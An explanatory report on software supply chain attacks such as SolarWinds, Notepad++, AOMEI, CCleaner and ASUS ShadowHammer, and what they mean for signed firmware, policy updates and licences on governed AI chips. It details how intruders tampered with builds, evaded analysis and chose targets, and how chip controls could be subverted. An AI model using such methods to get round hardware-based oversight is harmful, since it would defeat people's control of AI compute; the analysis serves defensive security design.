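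The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still in use. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and the company could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Some update channels, such as those built on The Update Framework, limit what a thief can do with a single stolen key.

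### Signatures over the life of a chip

On a governed chip, the manufacturer's firmware, policy updates, licences and attestation reports would all depend on signatures. The flexHEG design has one advantage over Windows because its guarantee processor accepts policy updates only from a short list of named signers, with no certificate hierarchy in which an old intermediate authority could go unnoticed.

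Chip licences most closely resemble the Terminal Services certificates, since an automated service would issue them in large numbers to outsiders. In the embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025, the chip's owner also sends the authorising body the random number that the body signs. If the same signing key could approve firmware, an owner might submit the hash of a firmware file instead and receive a valid approval. To prevent this, the designers would need to use a separate key for each purpose and make the chip reject any key used for the wrong one.

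Requiring k of n signatures gives less protection against a broken algorithm than against a stolen key. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, all the signers approve the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who could find a SHA-256 collision could submit a harmless file for approval, then attach all the signatures to a malicious file with the same hash. Nobody is known to be close to finding one, but MD5 also looked sound when it came into use.

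The algorithms would have to remain secure for years. Petrie and Aarne cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that a chip generation stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. They also expect that some AI development after 2030 may run on hardware installed before then. Chips no longer good enough for frontier work could be used for other work for longer.

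Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that would withstand a quantum computer. Today's common schemes rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve, so its owner could calculate a signing key from the public key. Every guarantee processor would contain the public keys of all the approvers, so an attacker with such a machine could forge all k signatures. Petrie and Aarne say that progress in AI could plausibly speed up quantum computing.

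One could argue for waiting to switch to quantum-resistant signatures. A spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but nobody can use a quantum computer to forge a signature until one exists. Guarantee processors may need an update every few months anyway, and Petrie and colleagues suggest the approvers could shorten this interval if necessary. One of those updates could replace the signature algorithm. Windows had to keep accepting old signatures to support old software, but a guarantee processor needs only the current rules, so the approvers could retire a weak algorithm within a few months.

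But they would have to act before anyone could forge signatures, and a state with a working quantum computer might keep it secret. An update also cannot change an algorithm built into the chip's circuits, such as the one that checks the first piece of firmware at startup, so the case for using quantum-resistant signatures from the beginning is strongest for these parts.

It may also be hardest to do there. The smallest signatures in ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard that NIST published in 2024, are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current scheme. The extra size would hardly matter for a policy update. Even Petrie's off-switch, which uses 2,000 licences a day for each chip, would need only about 5 megabytes of signatures per chip each day. But his design relies on thousands of tiny security blocks, and a circuit for checking quantum-resistant signatures might not fit in one.

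## SolarWinds and what a valid signature proves

Better signature algorithms would not have stopped the attack on SolarWinds. The intruders altered the company's network-management software, Orion, while a server was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to its customers, whose machines correctly accepted the signature as genuine.

What failed was build integrity. The machines checked the signature on the package m, but their owners also depended on

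m = Build(reviewed source code),

where Build is the vendor's compiling process. The signature check cannot test this equation, and neither can a customer who doesn't have the source code.

### One file, replaced during each build

Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US government used Orion to manage their networks, according to Krebs on Security (2021). SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity on the company's systems to September 2019. A few months later, SolarWinds moved that date back after finding that the intruders had had access to its development systems and email since about January 2019, if not earlier. The company could not establish how they first got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another vendor's product, guessed passwords, or a deceived employee.

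The intruders took files that probably contained Orion's source code. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes they apparently made only to test whether they could insert code into a build. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that these tests continued through November. In February 2020 the intruders began inserting a working backdoor.

They did this with a program on the build server that investigators named SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did and checked once a second for a running compiler. When it found one, it checked whether the software being compiled was Orion. If so, it replaced one of Orion's source files with an altered copy before the compiler read it, then restored the original once the compiler had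 finished.

A failed build would have prompted programmers to investigate, so SUNSPOT's makers took care to avoid one. SUNSPOT checked the source file's hash and left the file alone if SolarWinds had changed it. The makers also suppressed the compiler warnings their code would have caused. They seem to have included a way to stop SUNSPOT that let it finish any replacement under way, since stopping halfway could have left a damaged file.

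SolarWinds said in a December 2020 filing to the US financial regulator that the backdoor was not in its source code repository (the filing is reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident*, 2020). A repository is where a company stores its code and records who changed each line. Reviewing the stored code would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

### What the backdoor did on customers' machines

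The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor and named it SUNBURST. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that SolarWinds signed the altered component on 24 March 2020. Several altered updates, signed from March to May, appeared on SolarWinds' website.

After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then ran only on machines that belonged to an organisation's managed network, and a laboratory test computer might not belong to one. If it found certain security or analysis tools running, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some others. A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a week before installing it widely would have seen nothing wrong.

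SUNBURST then reported to its operators through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers constantly use to convert names such as example.com into numerical addresses. It looked up names that contained an encoded version of the victim's network name. The operators controlled the directory entries for those names, so they could tell from each lookup which organisation had installed the update. Their reply could make the backdoor shut down permanently, keep waiting, or contact a server for commands. FireEye found that SUNBURST disguised its later traffic as Orion's ordinary reports to SolarWinds.

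The operators could then copy and run files on the machines they had chosen. On some networks they installed a second-stage payload, which is further malware sent only to selected victims. Once they had working logins, they often removed the backdoor and moved around the network as if they were employees, so removing Orion at that point would not have removed the intruders.

### How many customers it reached

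*SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes a filing in which SolarWinds said it had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. SolarWinds based the 18,000 figure on downloads, though news reports often gave it as the number of victims. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact its operators.

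Far fewer organisations suffered a deeper intrusion. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser for cyber, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). She expected that investigators might find more. Many of the companies were technology firms whose products could be used to reach more victims.

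SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about one in 180 of those who downloaded it. Both counts may be right, because the same group also got into organisations by other routes. But the estimate relies on a sample of DNS records, and SolarWinds had an interest in a low number.

The operators ignored most of the machines they could have entered. But the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) says the attack gave them the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.

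### How FireEye found it

The discovery began in late November 2020, when FireEye's staff investigated an alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. The employee had not registered it. Kevin Mandia, the company's chief executive, told Congress that more than 100 employees worked on the investigation that followed (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*).

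FireEye announced on 8 December that a state had probably attacked it and taken tools it used to test customers' defences. It did not yet know how the intruders had got in. After following almost every other lead, its investigators examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers. They decompiled the whole Orion platform, converting the machine code back into a form specialists can read, and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next day, almost nine months after SolarWinds had signed the altered component.

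Before FireEye found the SUNBURST backdoor, at least two customers had asked SolarWinds about suspicious activity that the company now thinks may have come from it. SolarWinds investigated the first case with the customer and two outside security firms but did not find the cause. So specialists could examine an affected system and miss the backdoor. FireEye found it only after the intruders made a mistake elsewhere.

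FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy then used SUNBURST's built-in shutdown response to stop the backdoor on machines still running it. This did not expel the operators from networks where they had already found another way in.

In April 2021 the US government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the SolarWinds hack and said its intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that judgement. The British government agreed. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. Russian officials had disputed earlier reports that Russia was involved.

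### Comparing independent builds

The most direct test of build integrity is to compile the source code again somewhere else and compare the results. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Lamb (2025) explains in *Free software activities in October 2025* that several outside parties can then agree on whether someone has compromised a build.

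Most software does not compile to an identical file every time by default. Compilers often write the time or the name of a folder into the finished file, and they may process source files in whatever order the disk lists them. A hash comparison cannot distinguish a harmless timestamp from a backdoor, so programmers have to remove these variations first, usually by keeping the date, the order of the files and the exact version of every tool the same for each build.

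A reproducible build of Orion on a clean machine would have exposed SUNSPOT, because the clean copy would have lacked the backdoor. It would also have exposed the trial changes in October 2019, four months before the intruders began inserting the backdoor. But this check required Orion's source code, which was not public, and a separate machine. SUNSPOT would also have altered a second build on the infected server.

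SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login details, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way. This protects much better against outsiders, but customers still have to trust the company's account of the comparison.

Rebuilding software won't reveal a backdoor already in its source code. In 2024 a developer hid a backdoor in the official source release of XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, after spending about two years gaining the trust of its maintainer. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that release would have got the same backdoor and a matching hash.

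A corrupted compiler could also compromise the software of everyone who uses it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to certain programs and adds the same ability to any new copy of itself. The source code of the compiler and the programs would look clean. Reproducible builds make this risk harder to avoid in one respect, because every party normally has to use the same compiler to get the same file.

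Computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for backdoored compilers. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler's machine code differs from the suspect's, but it should behave identically because it comes from the same source. The tester then uses it to compile that source again. If the suspect compiler is an untampered build of its own source, compiled with itself, and the build is reproducible, the final file will match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A corrupted compiler would fail the test unless the unrelated one contained the same backdoor.

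### Build records and isolated machines

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code used to build a file, the machine that compiled it, and the file's hash. A customer can compare this record with what the vendor says it should contain.

in-toto, an open-source framework, does this for each step of production. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. The person or machine responsible for a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. Before installation, a program checks that each step started with the files that the previous step produced. It would notice if someone replaced a source file between downloading it and starting the build.

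SUNSPOT replaced the source file during a build step and restored it afterwards. in-toto's standard tool records the incoming files before it starts the compiler, but SUNSPOT made the replacement after the compiler had started. The record would therefore have contained the correct hash for the source file and the hash of a package with a backdoor. in-toto can also compare independent builds by requiring several machines to carry out the same step and report the same hashes, which would have caught the difference if one of the machines was clean.

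The SLSA framework focuses more on the service that compiles the software. Its first build level requires only that provenance, a record of how the package was built, exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign that record. The third also requires the service to prevent one build from influencing another and to keep the signing key away from the build's own commands. An intruder who controlled the service could still obtain a valid record for a tampered package.

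Isolating each build makes that control harder to gain and keep. SUNSPOT depended on a build server that SolarWinds reused. If the company had created a fresh virtual machine for each build and deleted it afterwards, the implant would have disappeared with the first one. To persist, the intruders would have needed to alter the template for those machines or the system that created them. They had many months and stolen logins, so they might have managed it, but they would have had fewer places to hide the implant.

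These defences also differ in how they handle other kinds of tampering.

| Kind of tampering | Independent rebuilds | Build provenance | Isolated build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant on one build server, as at SolarWinds | Caught | Probably missed unless several machines must agree | Harder to install and keep in place |
| Package replaced after the build | Caught | Caught if customers check the record | No effect |
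| Stolen signing key used on a package built elsewhere | Caught | Caught if the thief cannot also sign provenance | No effect |
| Backdoor in the reviewed source code | Missed | Missed, but the record identifies the source version | No effect |
| Backdoor in a compiler that everyone uses | Missed without a further test | Missed | No effect |

### How widely projects use these defences

Reproducible builds are furthest along in free software, where anyone can get the source code. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that software at Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, would block new packages from entering the next release if others could not reproduce them. It would also block packages already there if an update made them unreproducible, but older packages that never met the standard could stay. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that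 the team would allow exceptions and hoped their number would fall.

A rule like this helps users only if somebody rebuilds the software. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, runs a service that monitors Debian's published packages and tries to reproduce them. The openSUSE Linux distribution has added support for checking reproducibility to its build service, according to a later monthly report from Reproducible Builds (2026). The Mail Archive lists the first release of a tool that connects rebuild results to apt, the program that installs packages on Debian. The tool could let a customer's machine refuse a package that nobody else has reproduced, which a signature check alone would not do.

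Some smaller projects claim to go further. A commenter on Hacker News (2026), apparently a developer of the Linux distribution stagex, wrote that several maintainers must rebuild every release on their own hardware and sign the result. The same commenter criticised Debian for relying on compiled tools from other parties. This is one person's description of their own project, but a group of governments would need a similar arrangement.

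Companies that distribute software can also interfere with the comparison. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. If a store changes an app before delivering it, users have to confirm that the changes are harmless before they can compare the file with their own build.

Provenance is easier to add than reproducible builds because the software doesn't have to compile identically every time. npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, accept signed provenance, but at the end of 2025 publishers could still upload packages without it. In April 2025, in-toto reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. For closed commercial software such as Orion, outsiders usually have only the vendor's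 description of how it is built.

### Several signatures on one build

The flexHEG rule that at least k of n parties must sign new firmware protects against a stolen key. It gives much less protection against firmware altered before signing if all the signers receive the finished file from the same place.

Suppose five governments hold signing keys, any three can approve an update, and country C compiles the firmware. An intruder on C's build server adds a backdoor without touching the source code. Officials in countries A and B review the source code, find no problem, and sign the file that C sends them. C signs it too. The guarantee processor now has valid signatures from three governments on a backdoor that none of them has seen, and the intruder had to break into only one country's systems.

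Publishing the source code does not prevent this unless A and B also compile it on their own machines and sign only if the hashes of their builds match the hash of C's file. They would then find the difference and refuse to sign, leaving the firmware with one signature instead of three.

The number of signers who need to do this depends on the approval rule. If r of the n signers rebuild the firmware properly and refuse a file that does not match, a tampered file can collect at most n − r signatures. The processor is certain to reject it only if

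n − r < k, or r ≥ n − k + 1.

If an update needs three of five signatures, at least three signers must rebuild it. If only two do, an intruder could get the other three to sign. If all five must sign, one signer who rebuilds it is enough, because a single refusal blocks the update. This assumes that the intruder has not also compromised the machines of the signers who rebuild. Signers are more likely to fail together if they share suppliers and tools.

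The guarantee processor cannot detect whether a signer rebuilt the firmware or trusted someone else to do it. Each government may be tempted to rely on the others, especially if it has few specialists. The safest arrangement is therefore for every signer to rebuild every release and publish the hash and a record of its build before any of them signs. The builds would need to be reproducible from the start, because otherwise a government that disliked a new rule could cite a harmless difference between two builds as a reason to delay it.

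Some policy updates would not need rebuilding. If an update changes only the training limit in a settings file, the signers can read the number and sign the file directly. They would need to check that the program displaying the file showed the exact bytes they were signing, and to understand how the existing firmware would use the new value. This is one reason to keep rules in short, readable files where possible. Such files would also suit the ten-minute updates that Dalrymple proposed, which would leave little time to rebuild firmware.

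Manufacturers may resist giving foreign governments their firmware source code, which can contain trade secrets. A manufacturer could instead let inspectors compile the code in a secure room and take away only the hash. Each government would still have to trust the machines in that room, so the inspectors would ideally bring their own.

Two governments can check firmware by each compiling the same firmware and comparing hashes, but they cannot check the circuits this way, because neither can compute a hash of a finished chip to compare with the published design. They could inspect samples under a microscope, but this is slow, usually destroys the chip and provides little evidence about the chips they did not open.

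## Attacks on the servers that deliver updates

The SolarWinds intruders had to alter the product before the company signed it. Other attackers have left the vendor's code alone and taken over only the servers that deliver it. In the 2017 attack through M.E.Doc, the intruders controlled the update server and probably had access to the source code too. How much an intruder can do with the servers alone depends on what the customer's machine checks for itself.

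### Notepad++ and the redirected requests

Notepad++ is a free Windows text editor that many programmers and system administrators use. Its updater got the address of the latest installer from a script on the project's website, then downloaded and ran it. The website was on a commercial hosting company's server, which other customers also used.

CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of the French academic network, reproduces statements by the developer and the hosting company. The company's logs indicate that the intruders lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when scheduled maintenance updated its kernel and firmware. But until 2 December they still had logins for the company's internal services, which they could have used to redirect requests. The company found no sign that they had targeted any other customer on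 the server. A security expert who investigated thinks the attack stopped on 10 November. The developer estimates that the compromise lasted from June until 2 December.

A redirected Notepad++ updater received a reply containing the attackers' address instead of the project's. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* explains that the file containing the address was unsigned before version 8.8.8, released in November 2025. The updater also did not adequately verify the installer it downloaded. The attackers therefore did not need to change the program itself, and Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports no evidence that they reached its source code.

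The attackers used this access sparingly. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. The machines belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia; a government organisation in the Philippines; a financial organisation in El Salvador; and an IT service provider in Vietnam. Kaspersky could count only the attacks its own products recorded. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, later found that the campaign had also affected organisations in the United States and Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*.

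Rapid7 was the first to publicly attribute the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-aligned espionage group active since at least 2009. It has "moderate confidence" in this attribution, based on similarities in methods and tools.

The developer repaired the updater in stages. Version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, checks both the installer's signature and the certificate behind it. A valid signature alone would show only that someone with a trusted certificate had signed the file, so attackers could pass the check with another company's genuine program. Version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, also checks a signature on the file that contains the installer's download address. ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) notes that the installer now comes from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the address file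 from the project's own website.

### AOMEI Backupper and the matching checksum

AOMEI's backup program did check the archives it downloaded, but the attackers could supply the checksum it used. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, traced the attack to a channel that AOMEI used for promotional pop-ups. The program regularly fetched two configuration files from AOMEI's servers. One contained the address of an archive and its expected checksum, a hash that the program compared with that of the downloaded archive. The other specified which page to display.

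The attackers changed the first file to point to their own archive. They changed the second to open a page from that archive in a one-by-one-pixel window, and the page started the malicious program. After five to ten minutes they restored the original files. The researchers found no software defect that the attackers had exploited.

If u is the address in the configuration file, h is the checksum, and m is the archive downloaded from u, the program's test was

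H(m) = h.

An attacker who can edit the file can choose any archive m′, compute H(m′), and write the result in place of h, so the test always succeeds. AOMEI used MD5, the hash function that Flame's makers had exploited, but SHA-256 would have been no better here because the attackers didn't need a collision.

Such a checksum can still detect a download that was damaged in transit. It can also reveal tampering by an intruder who controls the server that stores the archives, if the checksum comes from a server the intruder cannot reach. It gives no protection against someone who can change both the file and the checksum.

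### Why AOMEI found nothing wrong

On 28 May 2026, security software made by ManageEngine, the researchers' employer, recorded AOMEI's program installing a remote-administration tool at two unrelated organisations in different countries. One of the organisations raised the issue on 7 June, and ManageEngine warned AOMEI that day. AOMEI replied that someone must have altered the content in transit.

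ManageEngine disagreed. According to Help Net Security, both machines had fetched the files from AOMEI's own addresses over HTTPS and through unrelated networks. This was good but not conclusive evidence against rerouting, since the Virtualizor attackers obtained a valid HTTPS certificate for traffic they had rerouted. AOMEI later found traces of an intrusion on its servers.

The attackers had made the denial easy to believe. When ManageEngine's researchers requested the same files in June, they also received clean copies, and the malicious program had deleted itself from the affected machines. The researchers found a matching sample in VirusTotal, a public malware database, and began monitoring AOMEI's servers continuously. On 16 July they caught a malicious version that was available for only a few minutes. AOMEI said its initial review found no evidence of a breach. Google's investigators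 recorded another episode four days later.

Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, quote AOMEI as saying that it fixed some possible weaknesses after the first warning but could not find the cause. The company said it identified the intrusion only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the tampering, which let AOMEI's staff search the server logs and compare files. The explanation is plausible because anyone who inspected the servers at another time would have found the right files. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) states that its investigators had never encountered a supply chain attack with such short windows.

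Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Google identified victims in 11 countries, but any copy of the program that checked in during a window could have received the malware. By 20 October, AOMEI had not identified or notified the affected customers. Google has not linked the attackers to any country. Their malware stopped running on machines that appeared to be in China, but the researchers warn that this could be a deliberate false clue.

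### cPGuard and the stolen upload key

The stolen key let the cPGuard attacker upload to the storage that customers' servers already used, so the attacker did not have to redirect anyone. Zorz reports that the attacker had registered as a customer under a false name the day before and installed a free trial to study how cPGuard communicated with its licensing system. Within hours, the attacker could run commands on the billing and licensing server and had begun collecting the records of about 7,900 customers.

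Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November, the attacker uploaded eight fake versions of cPGuard. About 2,950 servers then ran the update as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine. The update was a short script that collected password hashes, login keys and cloud storage keys. According to OPSShield's first report, the script sent them to the company's own licensing server, where the attacker could retrieve them through a compromised account. That traffic would have been hard for a customer's firewall to distinguish from an ordinary licence check.

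### What a signature check would have stopped

A proper signature check on the customer's machine would have blocked most of the damage in all three cases if the machine had accepted only updates signed with the vendor's own key or certificate, and if the vendor had kept the signing key off the delivery servers. Keeping the key off those servers matters for cPGuard because its attacker also copied three of OPSShield's cloud servers, and could have stolen a signing key stored on any of them.

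| Case | Signature check on the package | Signature check on the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Notepad++ | Stops the malicious installer | Stops the updater from following the attackers' address |
| AOMEI Backupper | Stops the malicious archive, but not the theft of password hashes through pop-ups | Stops both |
| cPGuard | Stops the fake update if the attacker lacks the signing key | Adds little, since the machine already rejects the package |

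The AOMEI case shows why signing the package is not always enough. On 20 July the attackers also used the pop-ups to make machines send Windows password hashes to a server they controlled. This required no malicious program, so it could succeed even where security software had blocked the malware. A program should therefore also check who wrote a server's instructions before acting on them.

Signed metadata provides that check. The vendor signs the metadata file, and the machine verifies the signature before using anything in the file. The checksum then becomes useful, because an intruder who changes it invalidates the signature.

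The protection a signature gives depends on where the vendor signs the file. If the delivery server writes and signs a reply to each request, an intruder on that server can get false replies signed too. A vendor can avoid this by signing one file for each release on a separate machine and then uploading it. The intruder could still send an old signed file or withhold the new one. The Update Framework addresses both problems.

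A signature also protects a machine only if the machine rejects files whose signatures are invalid. On 20 January 2026, attackers used a regional update server of the Indian antivirus product eScan to distribute a malicious file for about two hours. The Hacker News' *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware* (2026) reports that the file's digital signature was fake and invalid, but customers' computers ran the file anyway. The file then blocked further eScan updates, so affected customers had to contact the company for the fix.

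### Servers that deliver licences to chips

A flexHEG guarantee processor would check the signatures on every policy update and licence, so an intruder on a delivery server could withhold or delay these files but not forge them.

For a text editor, a missing update leaves the old version running. A chip that needs licences eventually stops. Suppose each licence lasts L days, the expiry dates are spread evenly, and owners fetch a new licence only when the old one runs out. If an intruder blocks delivery for D days, the share of chips that have stopped by the end is

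D / L, or all of them if D is at least L.

The Virtualizor attackers controlled some of that company's traffic for about 33 hours. A blockage of that length would stop about 1.5% of chips with 90-day licences, and about 20% of chips with licences of just under a week, as in Petrie's 2024 example. It would stop every chip without licences in reserve if chips needed two licences a day, as he assumes for the embedded off-switch.

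Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. If they always fetched the next licence with ten days left, a blockage shorter than ten days would not stop their chips. But this would also keep a chip running for up to ten days longer after the authorities decided to stop it. Shorter licences would let the authorities stop chips sooner, but would also make it easier for an intruder on the delivery servers to stop them by blocking renewals.

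If machines accept unsigned files, each extra server gives attackers another place to insert a false one. Checking signatures removes this risk, so extra servers only make it harder to cut off a chip. An attacker would have to block all of them, as well as any courier with a memory stick. Governments could therefore let many organisations distribute licences, including some that they do not trust.

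This holds only for servers that pass on licences that are already signed. The embedded off-switch also needs a machine that can sign new licences at any hour, and an intruder who controlled that machine could issue licences to chips the authorities wanted to stop. OPSShield faced a milder version of this problem after the attacker ran commands on its licensing server, and it is now replacing the licence keys it issued.

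A chip authority could keep its signing key in a separate device that limits how many licences each chip receives. The device would still need a trustworthy list of the chips entitled to licences, and an intruder who could edit that list would not need to steal the key. If the chips accept that key only for licences, however, the intruder could start or stop them but not change their rules.

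## CCleaner, ASUS and the selection of targets

An attacker who reaches a million machines through an update channel may want only a few of them. The intruders at SolarWinds ignored most of the networks open to them, and the Notepad++ attackers redirected only some users' requests. Infecting many machines and acting on few is called selective targeting, and two earlier operations left unusually detailed evidence of how it works. The attackers who altered the Windows program CCleaner in 2017 chose their victims on their own server after infected machines reported to it. Those who hijacked ASUS Live Update in 2018 put the list of victims inside the malware.

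### How the backdoor got into CCleaner

CCleaner deletes temporary files and helps users manage installed programs. The antivirus firm Avast bought its maker, a small company called Piriform, on 18 July 2017, when intruders were already in Piriform's network. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) dates their entry to 11 March 2017, when they logged in to a developer's workstation through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. They got in at the first attempt, so they already knew the password. Avast can only speculate that the developer had used the same password for another service, which leaked it.

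The intruders worked at four or five in the morning, on computers that staff had left running. In April they installed ShadowPad, a toolkit for controlling computers remotely, on four machines, including a build server, and used it to record what Piriform's programmers typed. The first build of CCleaner with a backdoor dates from 2 August, two weeks after Avast bought Piriform.

Piriform released that version, 5.33, on 15 August. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's threat research group, found the backdoor on 13 September while testing a new detection tool with customers. Morphisec, another security firm, discovered it independently. The installer came from the official download server and carried Piriform's valid signature, and only one of 64 antivirus engines flagged it. The free edition of CCleaner did not update itself, so its users had to download the altered version manually.

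### Forty machines out of 2.27 million

The backdoor waited ten minutes and stopped if the user lacked administrator rights. Otherwise it sent the computer's name, its network domain, and lists of its installed and running programs to the attackers' server. Cisco Talos later obtained a copy of the server's files, including a script that compared each machine's domain, internet address and name with three lists and sent a second-stage payload if it found a match. The program lists would have helped the attackers check that further malware would run on a chosen machine without crashing or alerting its security software.

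Cisco found its own domain among the targets. Security Affairs names others, including Google, Microsoft, Intel, Samsung, Sony and VMware. Talos took the list as a sign that the attackers wanted valuable intellectual property.

The database that Talos examined covered only four days, because the server had crashed on 10 September and the attackers had rebuilt it. In those four days more than 700,000 machines reported, and 20 received the payload. With help from US law enforcement, Avast then found a second server on which the attackers had saved the older data. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) gives the combined totals. Of about 2.27 million computers with the altered version, 1,646,536 contacted the server and 40 received the payload. The share selected was therefore

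40 / 2,270,000 ≈ 0.0018%, or about one in 57,000.

In the CCleaner attack, about one in 41,000 of the machines that contacted the attackers' server received the second-stage payload. The true number could be slightly higher, since 40 hours of data are missing.

Thirteen of the 40 machines belonged to Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecommunications company, and ten to the Japanese firm NEC, according to Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017). Samsung had five, and ASUS and Sony two each. Neither Chunghwa nor NEC was on the target list when investigators obtained the server, so the list alone would not have revealed the main victims. Avast infers that the attackers deleted the two names after delivering the payload.

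Avast does not know what the attackers did next. Its *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) suggests that they meant to install ShadowPad on the chosen machines, but Avast found it only at Piriform. A payload on one office computer doesn't prove that the attackers got into the rest of that company's network.

### The list inside ASUS's updates

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, installs Live Update on most of its machines to update drivers, firmware and applications. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that between June and November 2018 attackers distributed altered versions of the program from ASUS's own update servers, with genuine ASUS signatures.

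The attackers do not seem to have compromised ASUS's build system. Kaspersky (2019) found that they had taken a real ASUS file from March 2015, overwritten part of it without changing its size, and signed the result. They used two certificates with which ASUS had also signed at least 3,000 legitimate files, so revoking trust in the certificates would have affected those files too. The legitimate Live Update files that Kaspersky saw carried a different certificate, of a type that requires special hardware for the signing key. Kaspersky thinks the attackers could not reach that hardware, and either copied the ordinary certificates or used a machine at ASUS that held them. Customers' machines still installed the files signed with the ordinary certificates, so the better-protected key did not help them.

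Each altered file contained a table of MD5 hashes of MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network cards. The malware hashed the MAC addresses of the computer it was running on and looked for the results in the table. If it found a match, it downloaded more code from a website whose name resembled ASUS's. If not, it wrote a small file containing a date one week ahead and contacted no server.

Hashing the targets' MAC addresses did little to hide them. A MAC address has 48 bits, and the first 24 normally identify the manufacturer, which leaves about 17 million possibilities for each manufacturer code. A computer can hash all of them in seconds. Kaspersky recovered all of the more than 600 addresses it had found in over 200 samples.

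The list changed during the operation. F-Secure's *A Hammer Lurking In The Shadows* (2019) compared 12 versions and counted 18 target devices in June, 307 in early September and 18 again in October. The attackers only added devices until late September, then began removing some and adding others. F-Secure suggests they had drawn up a shortlist.

The same analysis shows that the 600 addresses represent fewer than 600 machines. The version with 307 devices contained 433 addresses, because the malware often required two addresses to match on the same computer. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* reports that one listed address belongs to a virtual adapter and is shared by everyone who uses it. This could mean more targets, but Kaspersky's technical report and F-Secure both found that the attackers paired such shared addresses with a second one. It is more likely that there were other targets because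 Kaspersky could read only the tables in the samples it had found, so the list may be incomplete.

### What remains unknown about the victims

Kaspersky does not know who the targets were or why the attackers limited themselves to so few. The download addresses no longer worked when F-Secure tried them, and neither company describes the code that the chosen machines were supposed to receive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *A Dangerous, Norm-Destroying Attack* (2019), suspected that an intelligence agency was behind the attack.

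The attackers must have collected the MAC addresses beforehand. Many belonged to wireless cards, so F-Secure thinks the attackers may have listened to wireless networks near the targets. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky told Dark Reading that the addresses may have come from earlier supply chain attacks such as CCleaner, though he was not sure. The CCleaner server's database did contain MAC addresses, which Avast used to count infected machines.

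Kaspersky discovered the attack on 29 January 2019 and met ASUS two days later. ASUS supplied every version of Live Update it had on record since the beginning of 2018. All were clean, so checking its own archive would not have revealed the attack. About a month after the warning, Kaspersky found that ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates.

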